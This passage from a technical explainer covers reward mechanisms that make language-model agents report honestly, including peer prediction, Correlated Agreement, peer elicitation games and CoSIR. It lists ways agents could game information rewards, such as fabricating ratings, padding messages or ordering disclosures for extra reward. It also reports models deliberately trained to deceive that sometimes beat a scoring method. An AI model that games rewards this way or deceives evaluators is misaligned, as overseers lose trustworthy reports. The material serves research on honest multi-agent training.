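Miller and colleagues anticipated collusion and suggested choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and occasionally paying an outside expert to check. They also showed how to fund each rater's reward from other raters' scores. The rewards then add up to zero, so the raters can't all gain by colluding.

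### Making empty reports worthless

Later methods are designed to pay nothing for a report everyone could have predicted. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) also asks people to predict how others will answer, and gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Kong and colleagues modify the original payments so that truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), everybody repeating the same report is still an equilibrium, but it pays no one except the first agent.

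Another approach compares reports across many tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) proposes a mechanism called Correlated Agreement, under which no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and reporting without looking pays strictly less. In a simple case, it pays two raters when their reports on the same product agree and subtracts the rate at which their reports on different products agree. In the earlier example, honest raters agree 62.5 per cent of the time about the same product and 54.5 per cent of the time about different ones, so they earn the difference, 0.08, on average. Raters who always report a good experience agree every time, whether the products are the same or different, so they earn 0.

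*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. The program divides the questions into two halves and, for each half, makes a table of how often each of the four possible combinations of two judges' verdicts occurs. If both judges say "correct" four times, both say "incorrect" four times, and they disagree once in each direction, the determinant of the table is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. A judge that always says "correct" leaves a row of zeros, so the determinant is zero. The judges' reward is the product of the two determinants.

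This method improved factual accuracy by more than 10 per cent over existing methods, without changing the models' parameters. But the payment doesn't depend on what each verdict means. If one judge reverses every verdict, both determinants become −15 and their product is still 225. The method avoids this by keeping each judge close to a starting policy that is assumed to be truthful.

Language models can also be trained on peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, the expert, to measure how much one model's answer helps to predict another's:

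score = log p(other answer given this answer) − log p(other answer)

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. They suggest that a weak expert is useful because it can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it is given.

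In theory, the subtraction means raters earn nothing by all giving the same empty answer, because an expert that already expects the answer learns nothing from seeing it. This holds only if the expert's expectations are right. Suppose all the raters in the product example switch to always reporting good experiences, but the expert still uses the old probabilities. Each report then earns log(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, while honest reports would earn about 0.015 on average.

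Groups of deceptive models sometimes beat the method. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. The method held up better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. In another test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

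Such payments are also easy to design badly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which uses language models for research in economic theory, describes an attempt to elicit honest grades through peer prediction. The system's internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the quantity used to score graders was independent of what each had observed, so a grader that always gave the same report would never do worse than an honest one.

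### A rating table split between agents

Peer prediction is for cases where the designer doesn't know the truth, but in a simulated task the designer knows it and can check each message directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) uses such checks in a method called CoSIR.

Two to four language-model agents have to choose the best of four options. A table rates each option −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, such as safety, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table. The agents discuss the options in ordinary language, and a program extracts every rating they state or ask for. In 45 per cent of the tasks, the ratings that all the agents can see point to a wrong option, so they have to exchange private ones to find the right answer.

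To value a rating, a Bayesian evaluator calculates what a perfect reasoner would believe after hearing it. It starts with all possible tables that have a single best option, treats them as equally likely, and discards those that conflict with what the listener has seen or heard. The probability that an option is best is the share of the remaining tables in which it is best.

A smaller version has two options, A and B, each with a single rating of −1, 0 or +1. Six of the possible tables have no tie, and A is best in three of them. If the listener learns that A's rating is +1, it knows that A is best, because B's rating must be lower. If it learns that A's rating is 0, B's could be −1 or +1, so it has learned nothing about which option is best.

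The evaluator then applies the logarithmic rule. Team surprisal is the sum of the agents' surprisal about the right option:

team surprisal = −Σ log₂ p(right option given what the agent knows)

A statement is worth the amount by which it reduces this sum. Suppose only one agent knows that option A has a safety rating of +1, and telling two teammates would raise the probability each assigns to the right option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each teammate's surprisal would fall from two bits to one, so the statement is worth two bits.

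Because each teammate has a 30 per cent chance of missing an ordinary message, the program multiplies this value by 0.7. It also deducts 0.01 for every statement, which leaves a reward of 1.39. To avoid infinite surprisal, it treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

The evaluator treats every table as equally likely, but the designers deliberately chose many training tasks in which the shared ratings are misleading. It therefore gives those ratings more weight than it should.

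### Rewards for asking and for using information

CoSIR values a question by how much a truthful answer would reduce team surprisal. In the example above, a truthful answer about the safety rating would reduce it by two bits, so the question is worth two bits as soon as a teammate asks it. The program limits this credit to two bits, reduces it if the asker has already heard a report of that rating, and scales it by the chance that the agent holding the rating will speak again.

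The agents also give private answers, which their teammates never see. The reward for a private answer is

p(chosen option given what the agent knows) + share of option totals calculated correctly

An agent can earn a high score for choosing the wrong option if the evidence it has received supports that option. This rewards good use of the available information instead of lucky guesses.

### What each safeguard prevents

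The reward for statements includes several protections against gaming.

| How an agent might game the reward | CoSIR's response |
|---|---|
| Invent a rating that happens to point to the right option | Only a true rating that matches the speaker's briefing or a report it received can earn a positive reward. An invented one earns at most −0.05. |
| Repeat a rating that everyone knows | The repetition reduces nobody's surprisal, so it only loses the 0.01 charge. |
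| Fill a message with irrelevant ratings | Each one loses 0.01. |
| Pass on a teammate's false rating | The statement earns −0.01, even if it raises belief in the right option. |
| State a false rating, then earn a reward for correcting it | The program values the correction as if the speaker had never made the false statement. |
| Ask for a rating it already has | The question earns no credit and loses 0.10. |
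| Ask again before the teammate has answered | The repeated question earns no further credit. |
| Ignore a question it could answer | The agent loses 0.10 on each turn that it leaves the question unanswered. |

The penalty for fabrication can be small because an invented rating earns no positive reward to offset it, so silence is always better. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had to weigh their penalty against whatever a prosecutor gained by persuading the juror. CoSIR would also reject the invented sighting in Among Us, even though the sighting named the right player.

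Unlike in Among Us, confident wording earns nothing extra, because the evaluator considers only which ratings a message contains.

### Results on seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on the rating tables and tested them on seven collaboration tasks not used in training. HiddenBench and SplitQA require agents to combine facts held by different teammates, and Silo-Bench requires them to calculate with data divided among them. The table gives scores in per cent for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, averaged over four runs. The middle column shows scores for a version trained on the same rating tables but rewarded only for the team's final result.

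| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat (solving problems in dialogue) | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm (answering under peer influence) | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration Tax | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Average | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

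The average rose from 47.6 to 51.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 29.7 to 33.7 for Gemma-3-4B. Outcome-only training added less than half a point for each model. CoSIR improved every task for every model, though some of the gains were smaller than the usual variation between runs. Two methods that left the models unchanged but gave them extra reasoning steps did better on a few tasks. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one point.

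This is good evidence that the whole training method works better than rewarding the outcome alone. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring information, because CoSIR also scored many alternative messages at each turn, while the outcome reward applied to whole discussions. Chen and colleagues also did not train versions without the evidence requirement, the fabrication penalty or the deduction for each statement, so it is unknown how much each safeguard contributed.

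Changes in the agents' conversations only partly support the main result. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3 per cent of their private facts after training, up from 68.5 per cent. In conversations from three of the tasks, a language-model judge flagged agents for ignoring teammates' input in 22.8 per cent of cases, down from 26.3 per cent. But it flagged withheld information about as often as before, and repeated steps in about 85 per cent of conversations both before and after training.

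One example shows how it helps to share facts that others can check. Four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in their combined lists. Before training, they exchanged counts without showing the words, and all answered 18. After training, one agent still reported a count of zero but also listed its words, which included "delta" twice. A teammate noticed the mistake, and all four gave the correct answer, 5.

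### When the order of true statements matters

A true rating can temporarily make the best option look worse. If that option is poor on one attribute and good on the rest, a listener that hears the poor rating first will lower the probability it assigns to the option. Chen and colleagues did not want to punish honest disclosure, so the information reward for a true, supported statement is never negative. The net reward can still be slightly negative after the 0.01 charge.

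This protection makes the total reward depend on the order of disclosure. The following example is derived from CoSIR's formulas, not observed in its agents. Suppose a listener gives the right option a probability of 1/4. A poor rating lowers this to 1/8, and a good rating heard afterwards raises it to 1/2. The changes are −1 and +2 bits, which sum to one bit. CoSIR replaces the −1 with 0, so the total reward is two bits.

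If the ratings are independent pieces of evidence, the good one alone would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.7. The table leaves out the adjustment for missed messages and the charge per statement.

| Order of disclosure | Listener's probability | Plain sum | Sum without negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rating, then good rating | 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Good rating, then poor rating | 1/4, 0.7, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.49 bits |
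| Both in one message | 1/4, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.49 bits |

The plain sum of rewards telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, but the sum without negative rewards does not. An agent that maximised the second sum would have a reason to disclose bad news first, to collect more reward for the recovery. CoSIR's detailed reward rules don't adjust for this. The only related rule concerns speakers that correct their own false statements.

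The possible gain is limited because a listener that has already heard a rating learns nothing from hearing it again. A speaker also needs a good idea of which option is best before it can tell which ratings will lower the listener's probability.

CoSIR's training method further reduces the incentive because it credits each turn separately instead of adding up rewards over the discussion. An agent therefore gains nothing on its first turn by preparing for a larger reward on its second, so it would learn to state the good rating first. But the agent then receives only the 0.01 penalty whenever it states the poor rating, which gives it a slight reason to leave that rating out.

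Crediting each turn separately also removes an incentive to withhold facts until somebody asks for them. If the agent with the safety rating volunteers it, the statement earns 1.4 bits after the adjustment for missed messages. If the agent waits for a question, the question earns 2 bits and the answer another 1.4, so agents trained to maximise the team's total reward over a discussion would do better to wait.

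A designer could remove the effect of order by calculating the change over the whole discussion and dividing it equally between the true statements. In the example, each rating would earn half a bit in any order. But this gives less precise feedback, and it fails when the discussion as a whole lowers the probability of the right option. The total is then negative, so however it is divided, at least one true statement must get a negative reward.

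### Training messages without a reward

Designers can also avoid paying for messages altogether. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose MARL-CPC, in which agents learn what to say by summarising what they see. Each agent has a network that turns its observation into a message and another that tries to reconstruct the observation from everyone's messages. Training maximises

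log p(own observation given all messages) − KL divergence of own message probabilities from uniform

The agents still learn their actions from reward, but this training signal never reaches the networks that produce messages. A speaker therefore can't learn to send whichever messages bring the most reward.

In the simplest test, two agents each had to choose left or right, but only one of them could see which was correct. Each earned 1 for its own correct choice and −0.1 for a wrong one, so the informed agent gained nothing by helping the other. If the uninformed agent guesses, the pair earns 1.45 on average. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than agents that could not communicate. With MARL-CPC, the total came close to the maximum of 2.

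Yoshida and Taniguchi also tested an observer that could see where a reward was buried but earned nothing when its partner dug it up. MARL-CPC again did better than agents that learned their messages from reward. Replacing the messages with random ones after training significantly reduced performance, which is evidence that the partner used them. Even when both agents shared a reward, pairs that learned their messages from it learned more slowly and ended with a lower score.

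Reconstruction is still a proxy for useful communication, because it doesn't distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones. The observer had 20 symbols for 16 possible locations, so it could report the location exactly. Suppose it also saw an irrelevant wall in one of 16 colours. It couldn't convey both facts in one symbol. Reporting the colour would help reconstruct its observation as much as reporting the location. The method also depends on agents not competing directly, since competitors could be harmed by revealing what they see.

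### What a table of facts leaves out

CoSIR avoids the problem of irrelevant details because the designer has defined exactly what the team needs to decide. Few real tasks come with a complete table and a known best option. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. A language model could judge the statements instead, but agents could exploit its mistakes.

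Even within the rating task, the evaluator can't reward everything a good teammate might say. Proposing a plan, explaining a choice or admitting uncertainty earns no statement reward unless the message also contains a rating. A correct inference from ratings the listener already has earns none either, because the evaluator scores messages as if the listener had already worked out everything that follows from those ratings.

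Real listeners make mistakes. If one agent adds up an option's ratings wrongly, a teammate's correction could change the team's decision, but its information value in CoSIR is zero. The trained agents nevertheless tried to correct errors more often in MathChat, where the share of Qwen3-8B's messages that did so rose from 2.5 to 11.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many of those corrections were right.
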